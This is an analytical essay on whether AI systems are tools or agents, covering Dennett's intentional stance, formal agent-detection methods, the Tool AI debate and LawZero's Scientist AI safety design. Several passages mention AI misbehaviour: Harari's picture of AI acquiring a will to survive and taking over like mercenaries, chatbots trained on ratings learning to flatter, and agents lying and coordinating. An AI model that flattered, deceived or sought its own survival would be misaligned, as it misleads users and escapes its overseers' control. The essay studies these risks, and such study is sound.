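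Choice of means is the most familiar of the four properties. A builder decides how to put up the house a client ordered, and a sheepdog finds its own path around the flock. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a range of AI systems, from tools that only propose actions, which a person must approve, to systems that run continuously unless a person overrides them. Rehak observes that engineers originally called a machine "autonomous" when it had more flexibility in its choice of means, while people still set its goals and rules.

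In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) argues that opacity marks a break in the history of technology. Vacura traces five stages, from sticks and hammers through levers and engines to machines with built-in logic and finally neural networks. The car belongs with the engines and can still extend its driver, who steers through a narrow gap without comparing measurements, much as a person walks through a doorway. Nobody can fully reconstruct why a large neural network produced a given output from a given input. Vacura concludes that such systems are tools only in the way that dogs are, since people train dogs for human purposes but can't predict everything they will do.

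The comparison with dogs is helpful, but the division between older machines and newer AI looks too sharp. Vacura calls the older, rule-based machines fully predictable, but Turing's small number program was rule-based, and nobody who saw only its replies could predict them. Turing could at least trace each step afterwards, which the developers of a neural network usually can't do.

Substitution is the hardest of the four to find in earlier artefacts. In 1960 the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described the usual division of labour, in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work. Today a person can ask one AI system what to do, have another do it and ask a third whether it went well, which hands over most of the work Licklider assigned to people. A car cannot choose the purpose of a journey,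 and a dog cannot review its own training. A company's owner can leave planning to managers and checking to auditors, but they are people, not artefacts. Substitution also weakens Green's account of the calculator, in which the engineer supplied the purpose and the judgment.

A user who asks a model for ten business ideas and picks one has still chosen a goal, though perhaps without much thought. Proposing goals is also different from having the authority to adopt them. A speechwriter, for example, can suggest a position, but the politician decides whether to take it.

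### Harari's claim that AI is an agent

At Davos, Harari said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent that can learn, change and make decisions by itself, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and to one that can invent new kinds of knives. He also told the partly legendary story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that their hosts were rich and weak, and took over the country. Harari thinks leaders who expect AI to fight their wars are overlooking the same danger.

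These images concern different properties. A knife that invents knives can do many kinds of tasks and choose how to do them, as current AI agents can. The knife that commits murder has chosen its own goal, as the mercenaries did when they decided to stay. The mercenaries had minds and interests of their own before Vortigern hired them. Harari says that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", which would make the mercenaries a closer analogy for AI, but generality and opacity alone don't show that an AI has such a will.

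Harari's contrast with companies is better. If the technology company Alphabet buys another firm, human executives make the decision, even though the law treats Alphabet as a person. Harari argues that AI systems will soon be able to make such decisions without any executives. An AI that did so would replace the executives, and this distinguishes an AI-run company from an ordinary one whether or not the AI has a will to survive.

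### Replies from defenders of the tool view

*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) answers an earlier version of Harari's claim, made on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan holds that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, adjusting its conduct along the way) and self-reflexivity (roughly, examining itself). On this view, machines currently lack these capacities, so AI remains something people use for their own goals.

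An agent such as Codex does show something like forethought and self-adjustment when it plans, runs a command, reads the result and changes course. Margaryan's case is stronger for intentionality and self-examination, if these involve more than behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to identify AI agents for legal purposes, defines agents only by their behaviour, as systems that tend to bring about particular states of affairs in complex ways. It does not claim that they feel fear or satisfaction. Harari and Margaryan disagree partly about whether the word "agent" should require more than behaviour.

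Rehak's conditions are stricter and include a conscious moment of decision. He argues that AI systems don't meet them because people set the systems' "intentions" from outside and because the systems behave deterministically, apart from random elements that developers build in. The point about determinism is weak. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that people also consist of mindless parts, so being made of such parts cannot by itself rule out even free will. His test is whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an intentional agent that has alternatives and controls what it does. The test is the same for humans, animals and machines, and does not require unpredictability. List leaves open whether any current AI system passes. His objection does not address Rehak's point about externally set goals, which matters most to the tool view.

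In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes automation, which encodes human skills in software, from an autonomous mind, which would set its own goals and cope with situations its makers never foresaw. He compares AI to a cartoon character, which can perform only the scenes that someone has planned. When he was writing, fully driverless taxis were just opening to the public in San Francisco, and he said that AI could not adapt to situations it wasn't designed for. That is no longer true, since people routinely give models tasks that no developer planned for, and the models often complete them. But his distinction still makes sense, because his idea of autonomy also includes setting one's own goals, and a system can become very good at adapting without doing that.

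Microsoft's *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* argues that AI presupposes human intelligence and extends it. People experience the world as made up of stable things, so that a cup remains the same cup as they walk around it. Language stores this understanding, and models learn it from text. The paper concludes that responsibility for AI's behaviour stays with the people who build it. Learning from human text is a good reason to call a model's abilities derivative, but it doesn't show that people direct how the model uses them. Accountants learned bookkeeping from others, but their teachers don't decide what goes into the accounts. The paper also claims that models, unlike people, have no experience to correct them. This is less true of an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again.

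David Holtgrave's *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) gives the best reply to the argument from opacity. He imagines a painter who buys a painting robot. Its pictures are unexpected at first, but with practice the painter learns how to instruct it and what results to expect. The painter then sees the robot as a complicated brush, even though a bystander sees two agents. Photographers also learn to use cameras without knowing all the physics inside, and an artist who throws dice can intend a result that depends on chance. Holtgrave concludes that people see agency in a machine when they lack the practical knowledge to use it.

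This works well for painting, where a failed canvas does little harm and the next job resembles the last. Practical knowledge is harder to get when an AI agent's tasks vary widely, a single mistake can do serious harm and the developer keeps replacing the model. Holtgrave also admits that a construction worker can be both an agent and a tool, and that it would be implausible to attribute the worker's mistakes to the employer's lack of practical knowledge. He still thinks an AI program's mistakes should be attributed to its user's lack of practical knowledge, but the more planning and checking the program does, the more its position resembles the worker's.

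Another argument for the tool view, made by Rehak, is that talk of AI agents diverts attention from the organisations that program, buy and deploy these systems for their own purposes. When a system doesn't serve those purposes, the organisations modify it, as one would a tool. In his reply in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, Shah adds that AI systems, unlike hammers, can obscure accountability. He attributes this to people deploying them as if they had agency, when they have none.

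The warning is sound, and a company should not be able to escape blame by saying that "the AI decided". But it concerns the effects of the word "agent", and those effects are avoidable. The dog owner in Bryson's example is still responsible, even though everyone agrees that the dog acts on its own. Similarly, we can call an AI system an agent and still ask who trained, sold and deployed it.

### Kind, degree and foresight

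Taken separately, the four differences are largely matters of degree. Systems can be more or less general and have more or less freedom in choosing steps. Opacity depends partly on time, since an engineer with a week to study a decision can learn more about it than an operator with two seconds. Substitution comes closest to a difference in kind, because a user who hands over both planning and checking may have no independent way to notice a mistake. But a user can also hand over only one of the two.

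Even a difference of degree can stop a conclusion about one machine from applying to another. A lorry is heavier and faster than a bicycle, so its driver needs a licence even though a cyclist does not. Whether a conclusion about cars also applies to AI depends on the reason for that conclusion.

The conclusion that people may own AI does not depend on AI being a mere tool, because people already own dogs and companies. An opponent of ownership would do better to argue that AI systems are moral subjects than that they are agents. Harari's fear of a takeover by mercenaries does seem to depend on a difference in kind, which is that AI systems have ends nobody gave them. For an AI system itself to be blamed, it would probably need even more than ends of its own, such as the capacity for self-examination on Margaryan's list.

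Two other conclusions depend on foresight. One is that a machine's makers or users can control it, which requires them to notice a problem in time to act. The other is that the user should answer for each thing the machine does, which is fair largely because the user could have foreseen it. Both conclusions can be false even for a machine with no mind.

Suppose a car's steering ran through Turing's number program, so that the driver could not predict which way the car would go when she turned the wheel. The car would have no purposes of its own, but it would not carry out her intentions either. If it ended up in a ditch, it would make little sense to blame her for steering badly. People might blame her for setting out in such a car, and they would certainly blame the company that sold it. An AI agent is far more predictable, since its users can usually foresee the general direction of its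 work. But where they cannot foresee or check a step, responsibility shifts in the same way, from the step itself to the decisions to sell and use the agent.

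## Mathematical definitions that separate devices from agents

When people cannot predict a machine's next step from its mechanism, they can sometimes predict it by assuming that the machine wants something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of agency on this idea, and computer scientists have since made it precise enough to calculate with. Their definitions concern how a system behaves, which is only part of what supporters and critics of the tool view disagree about.

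### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of nature to trace energy through the machine. From the design stance, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that nothing breaks. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent could predict their moves better, and so win more games, by working out the most rational move for a player that wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and adopting it is a practical choice.

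In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes how to predict a thing's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. This works on people almost all the time. It also works on clams, and even on lightning, which an electrician told Dennett "always wants to find the best way to ground". In 1971 Dennett had said only that people can predict such systems by ascribing beliefs to them, but by 1981 he held that anything this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

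If even lightning can be treated as having a goal, the stance rules out very little, so we need to know when attributing a goal is worthwhile. Bennett suggests in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that it is worthwhile when the goal unifies behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and physiology is unlikely to reveal what these have in common. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because a single mechanism explains why it closes its switch.

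By that standard, AI agents are good candidates. An agent asked to free up disk space might delete old downloads, compress a log or uninstall a program, and the goal connects these actions. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the stance is the best available way to explain what large language models do. Programmers normally understand software by what they designed it to do, but nobody wrote the rules a language model follows.

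### Comparing the two explanations with Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

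The observer starts by giving the two explanations equal odds, then watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that an agent would behave this way, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the same probability for a device, averaged over the rules it might follow. The observer can give simpler rules more weight, and in the ideal version each extra bit needed to write down a rule halves its weight.

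The following numbers are only an illustration. A system moves around a grid of 25 squares, with walls between some of them, and takes the single shortest path of ten steps to one square. (Without walls, no shortest path on such a grid is longer than eight steps.) A device that chooses among four moves at random would do this with a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. An agent's goal could be any of the 25 squares, and we can suppose that it takes the right step 90% of the time. So:

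- Agent: 0.9¹⁰ / 25 ≈ 0.0139
- Random device: 4⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095
- Odds: about 14,600 to 1 for the agent

A stronger alternative to the random device is one that has this exact route wired in and also gets each step right 90% of the time. It fits the behaviour as well as the agent does, so if the observer gives it the same weight of 1/25, the odds are even. But the observer would need some reason to favour that route in advance, such as having seen the wiring. Spreading the weight evenly over all of the more than a million possible sequences of ten moves brings the device back to 4⁻¹⁰. The agent then does better because its weight is spread over only 25 goals.

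An experimenter can distinguish an agent from a device with a wired-in route by moving the goal. Suppose the goal is a charging socket on the target square, and the experimenter moves it to another square. If the system then heads for the socket's new location, each step where the new path differs from the old one multiplies the odds that the system is an agent by 27, because an agent takes the right step with probability 0.9 and the device makes that particular mistake with probability 1/30. If the system goes to the old square, it may still be an agent whose goal is the square rather than the socket. Starting it from a different corner would help settle whether it is.

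A device could also pass the test by storing a separate route for every position of the socket, but its table would grow with each new wall or starting point, while "go to the socket" stays the same length. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaGo. Its network can play at a high level by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing that reaction mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. AlphaGo therefore counts as an agent, and so would a good chess program. People use both as tools, so being an agent in this sense can't be enough to refute the tool view.

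Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated triangle in a maze with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method strongly favoured the device explanation. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the method still favoured the agent explanation by nearly 100,000 to 1. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. The agent explanation fitted this run better only if the observer allowed agents to change their goals. The result therefore depends partly on which agents and devices the observer considers.

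Later work handles clumsy agents more systematically. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of how well a given goal predicts a system's behaviour at any level of competence. For each level of success, the measure takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, then finds which of these behaviours best predicts the system's. A low score means the system's success may be an accident. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) replaces the comparison of predictions with a check of whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having beliefs and acting rationally on them. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) extends the attribution of beliefs and goals to random processes with inputs and outputs.

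### Agents that would adapt if their actions had different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water well, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method could mistake such a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They also point out that when a system has only one yes-or-no choice to make, describing its behaviour by a goal can't be shorter than stating the behaviour directly.

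"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A company would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price, but a rock in a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider. The paper's main example is a mouse choosing between two squares on an icy floor. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%, so a mouse that tries to go right gets it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter changes the 90% to 10% and the mouse finds out, it should go left. The experimenter can also make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese.

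Under this definition, a driver is clearly an agent, and her car is a device she acts through. If a mechanic reverses the steering, so that turning the wheel left sends the car right, the car won't adapt, but the driver will as soon as she notices.

Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reward, whose behaviour stays fixed after training.

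A language model that only answers questions fits this pattern, because developers usually fix its weights before release. If readers started taking its jokes as instructions, it would keep joking until its developers retrained it. An agent running in a loop, however, can adapt to changes it observes or reads about without any change to its weights. If someone altered a computer so that the command for copying a file deleted the file instead, the agent could read the result, notice the problem and use another command.

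Whether training counts as part of the system therefore depends on which change we are considering. If the people who rate a model's answers begin to prefer flattery, further training will produce a more flattering model, and the adaptation happens at the company. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's fits this case fairly well, but fits the copying command less well, since nobody at the company decided how the agent should respond.

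The definition can also reveal goals that nobody intended. Some researchers worry that recommender systems push users towards extreme views because this makes their clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues show that this may not help. If developers build the model from past users' data, a change in how content influences people changes the model and therefore the recommendations, so the system adapts to its own influence on people.

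Kenton and colleagues describe a case in which their algorithm wrongly treats a robot and the person it helps as a single agent. The robot has exactly the same goal as the person but must infer the person's preferences from what the person does. The error resembles Bryson's suggestion that a robot with no goals except its user's is an extension of that user.

### Why general agents need a model of the world

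A car holds almost no information about where the roads lead, because the driver supplies it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a system which can reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must contain such information itself. They call this a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action, in each situation, will lead to each possible next situation. Researchers now also use the term for many other things, including video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes.

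Their theorem concerns an agent that can pursue goals with up to n sub-goals, where n is more than 1. An example with three is to clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to estimate the true probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

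√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101, so longer goals require a more accurate model.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery tile ten times. Before it starts, it must commit to one of two goals, either crossing cleanly at most three times or crossing cleanly more than three times. A competent robot will choose the more likely one. Repeating the choice with thresholds of four, five and so on shows where the robot switches, which reveals roughly how slippery the tile is.

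The theorem assumes a finite set of situations, all reachable from one another, with probabilities that never change and an agent that can see everything relevant. A computer connected to the internet doesn't meet these conditions. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. The original conditions may also be stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 situations and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that broke the theorem's conditions by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

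For a rare event with a probability of one in a thousand, the same agent with n = 101 could be wrong by nearly five times that probability. It could therefore be very competent and still treat a rare disaster as impossible.

Agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action need no world model, according to a second theorem in the paper. Such an agent has to identify the best action, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely each outcome is.

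The proof shows that a competent agent must contain a world model. It doesn't show that every general system is an agent, because a system could contain a world model without pursuing anything. Some safety proposals call for passive oracles, which only answer questions and which Richens and colleagues describe as essentially world models. Tool AI proposals also depend on the possibility of a system that has a world model but pursues no goals. But Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out a good plan for any well-defined objective without further experience. A passive general tool would therefore already contain much of what an agent needs, and someone could turn it into an agent by adding a goal and a program that searches for plans.

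### The objection that agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first making choices that the system itself doesn't settle. Richens is one of the co-authors, so this is not an attack from outside the field. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. Each part requires a choice:

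- **Boundary:** A person's stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, as with the blind man's cane.
- **Source of action:** Whether an action starts inside the system depends on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues concede this about their own method.
- **Goal:** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can seem to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
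- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule looks adaptive because its output varies with its input, and unadaptive because the rule never changes.

The last choice affects whether the language model in the loop counts as having adapted. Its behaviour changes when its input describes the altered command, but the rule that maps text to output stays the same, so an observer could reasonably answer either way.

The objection that agency depends on a frame of reference is correct, but it is less serious than it might seem. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and the police can still issue speeding tickets because everyone measures speed against the road. There is no such agreement yet for agency. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose the frame that predicts or explains best, which is close to Dennett's view. Dennett also denied that agency exists only in the observer's mind. In a passage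 that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, he says that a Martian who knew only physics would miss a real pattern in human behavior, and so would find an Earthling's successful predictions of other people miraculous.

Frame-dependence is as much a problem for people who say that AI is "just a tool". A company that draws the boundary around a model, its training and its engineers may see a product it directs, while a user who draws the boundary around the program on her screen may see something that picks its own steps. Both can be right, so neither description settles the matter for the other.

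### Where goals come from, and who owns the agent

The grid robot gets the same score whether its owner sent it to the socket or it chose to go there itself, but the definition of a tool depends on who set the goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies Aristotle's contrast between trees and artefacts to AI systems, and counts them as artefacts because design, training and deployment impose their goals from outside. Fourie adds that one system can have different goals at different levels, such as the trained model and the service built on it, and that these can conflict. Behavioural tests can help identify a system's goal, but finding out who, if anyone, chose it also requires looking at the system's history.

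*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down, from its principal, on whose behalf it acts. For example, a vendor can run an agent that takes its authority from a customer. Even an autonomous agent, which acts for nobody, has an owner in this scheme.

Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that in computer science an agent is an instrument that adds to people's capacities, whereas a legal agent extends the legal personality of the person it acts for. For example, an employee with the right authority can sign a contract that binds the employer. A program that meets a mathematical definition of an agent by choosing the shortest path through a maze doesn't thereby gain that power.

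These tests don't establish moral status either. In 1971 Dennett said that people can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer without deciding whether it is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. Similarly, someone can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and still see nothing wrong with throwing it away.

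## Whether a general reasoning system can be built to remain a tool

Engineers can write a program that works out a plan and carries it out, or one that works out the same plan and shows it to somebody. Supporters of Tool AI prefer the second kind, in which a very capable system informs and advises people but does not act on goals of its own. They expect it to bring most of the benefits of an agent with much less danger. Critics have mostly accepted that such a system could exist, but they doubt that it would be as safe as it sounds or that people would be content with it for long.

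### Karnofsky's prediction

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for Tool AI in 2012, when he criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for overlooking the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he uses Google Maps as his example of a tool. Google Maps scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky could, but it has no reason to trick anyone into taking a particular road.

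He described "tool mode" as a procedure with two steps:

1. Using a fixed set of data D, calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P.
2. Show the user a clear summary of the calculation, including A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well.

An agent has the same first step, but then it carries out A. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can have the software display A instead of executing it. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this. IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its top candidates with a score for each. A tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to a person.

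Karnofsky therefore predicted that a tool should be "our default picture" of how artificial general intelligence would work. He also considered the objection that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore research on safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That answer is reasonable, but it means a tool's safety depends on everyone who has a copy leaving the second step alone.

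### Plans that nobody can check

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the following month that most of the difficulty lies in the first step. A real route planner has too many possible routes to score them all, so it uses shortcuts to find a good one. A general planner would also need shortcuts, and to rank plans it would need a model of the world and an understanding of what the user wants. A mistake in any of these would make the plan worse, whether the system carried it out or only displayed it.

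The second step is hard too. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a tree of billions of move sequences. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky thought that requiring understandable plans would only shift the problem to the explanations, because the system would need some score for choosing among them. A score based on good results could favour a false explanation that leads the user to do the right thing.

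He also disputed the prediction, pointing out that cars change their fuel mix and computers reassign their memory without the user's approval. People forget about software that runs without their input.

*Tools want to become agents* adds an awkward case, in which a user asks an AI for the best plan that stays within the user's resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than anything else the user has, so the best plan may be to let the AI do the job. The AI could recommend this without having any ambition, and the recommendation might be correct.

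### Gwern's economic argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that competition would drive people from tools to agents. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much one can gain by speeding up part of a process. If human approval takes up a fraction h of the total time, then however fast the machine becomes, the whole process can speed up by a factor of at most

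1 / h

Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Even if the AI worked instantly, the whole job would be only six times faster, because approval would still take 10 minutes. As the AI gets faster, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, so the temptation to remove the person grows.

A person's approval can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Users also generally want the result more than the advice, so someone who asks for directions would often rather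 be driven there.

Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, run an experiment where it is uncertain, and spend more computation on the harder parts of a problem. An adaptive medical trial, for example, can sometimes stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do everything a tool can do and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act and just give advice.

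The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Even if it has, the proof only concerns performance, and a buyer may care about other things. A hospital might reasonably pay extra for a system that cannot alter prescriptions, just as some people prefer a bank account that bars withdrawals for a year. Gwern accepts that law and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

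### Services and forklifts

Two other writers took intermediate positions. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems each do a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a chip or testing another system. Together they could do whatever a single general agent could, including developing new services, but none of them would need broad goals of its own. Drexler still took worries about agents seriously, writing in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that "their importance is assumed, not debated". That post accepts that tools will probably be components of safe general systems, but warns that people could use the same methods to build unsafe agents.

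Today's industry resembles Drexler's picture in one respect, since agents often call on other programs and other agents. But one general model can translate text, write code and test it. The boundaries between these services then come from the instructions and permissions people give the model, which are easier to change than the limits of a program that can only translate.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a different division in 2023, in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. A forklift lifts heavy loads but goes where the driver steers it. Barak thought that most of a language model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a fixed body of text, which involves no action in the world, and that this training took about 99.9% of the computation for the chatbots of that time. A small additional layer then turns the predictor into a chatbot or a stock-trading agent. Barak didn't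 deny that people would build agents or that agents would be useful.

The forklift has no destination of its own, but that doesn't make the whole machine safe, because the layer on top provides one. The figure of 99.9% also no longer describes the leading systems, because Barak was writing before developers began training reasoning models by reward on a large scale.

### How the predictions turned out

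From 2022 to 2024, the evidence mostly supported Karnofsky's view. General systems reached the public as chatbots that answered questions and wrote drafts, and people decided what to do with the output. A commenter in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 discussion, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing this, but thought Gwern was winning the argument because people were already turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

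Gwern did win that part of the argument. By early 2025, as Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the leading companies were concentrating on agents that could plan and act across almost all human tasks. The reason was largely the one Gwern gave. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the companies do this because it makes business sense and users want it. By September 2026 there had been enough serious misbehaviour by agents for the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to publish *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

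Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate working out an action from carrying it out, but this separation made agents easier to build. A model that prints a command for a user to run needs only a fairly ordinary program, like the loop in Codex, to run the command itself. He was less right about how the tools would work inside. A chatbot does not score a list of options and display the results, and nobody can read its reasons from its weights. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead its user, but chatbots that developers trained on people's ratings learned to flatter. Yudkowsky had described a similar problem with scoring explanations, although this one appeared in a product that only produced text.

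Yudkowsky's side seems to have overestimated a different problem, the difficulty of giving a general system a common-sense goal. In 2017 the institute's Nate Soares illustrated it with the task of filling a cauldron, where the system might flood the room to make sure the cauldron was full. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion pointed out that ChatGPT interprets most requests sensibly. An agent that understands a request may still fail to keep to it over hundreds of steps, but the understanding came earlier and more easily than the cauldron example suggested.

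Gwern's claim about intelligence has a mixed record. The chatbots learned most of what they knew from static text, as Barak said. Later reasoning models improved a great deal by trying answers and receiving rewards, which fits Gwern's view better.

### How Scientist AI would work

Scientist AI is the most developed current attempt to build a general system without agency. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in the 2025 paper, and that June Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others, and its intelligence. LawZero wants to restrict the first two and increase the third.

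The central component, called the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* (2026) gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. A language model instead predicts the next word, so if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, it would become more likely to repeat them. LawZero would therefore rewrite the data before training. Direct measurements, proofs and program outputs would still be stated as facts, but almost everything else would be recorded as someone's claim. "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the person was right.

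This should also keep the Predictor from acquiring human aims. It treats text in which someone schemes to keep a job as evidence about that person instead of a pattern to continue.

The next requirement is that training never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero compares the danger to a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then loses on purpose to be right. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data, much like Karnofsky's D, and its developers may not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. If asked, it can still predict the consequences of an action, including those of publishing its own answer.

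A second component, the Explainer, proposes possible reasons, which the Predictor then judges. Take a bridge that may have to close this winter. The Predictor might directly give a 10% chance of closure. The Explainer suggests that the bearings may have cracked. The Predictor puts the chance of this at 20%, the chance of closure with cracked bearings at 40%, and the chance without them at 5%. The reasoned answer is then

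0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12

The two answers should agree, and training penalises the gap between them. Current language models are not reliably consistent in this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that their probabilities break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to one.

Ordinary software then decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor for p₁, the probability of some specified harm if it releases the answer, and p₀, the probability if it says nothing. It withholds the answer when

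log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor gives a 30% chance that answering would lead to harm. If the chance without an answer were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and almost any sensible threshold would block it.

### What the safety proof covers

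LawZero's main published result on whether this would be safe is a theorem. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the release check in place, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set level. They prove that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million with a C of 1,000, but the theorem would guarantee nothing with a C of a billion.

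The important question is therefore how large C and R are, and the paper offers arguments rather than measurements. It argues that R is tiny because a serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It also argues that C should be small because training contains no signal that favours harmful results. Both arguments are plausible, but mistakes can be coordinated without being planned. A network that has wrongly learned that a chemical is harmless will make the same mistake in every question about it, so one error in what it learned could lead it to underestimate danger across many questions.

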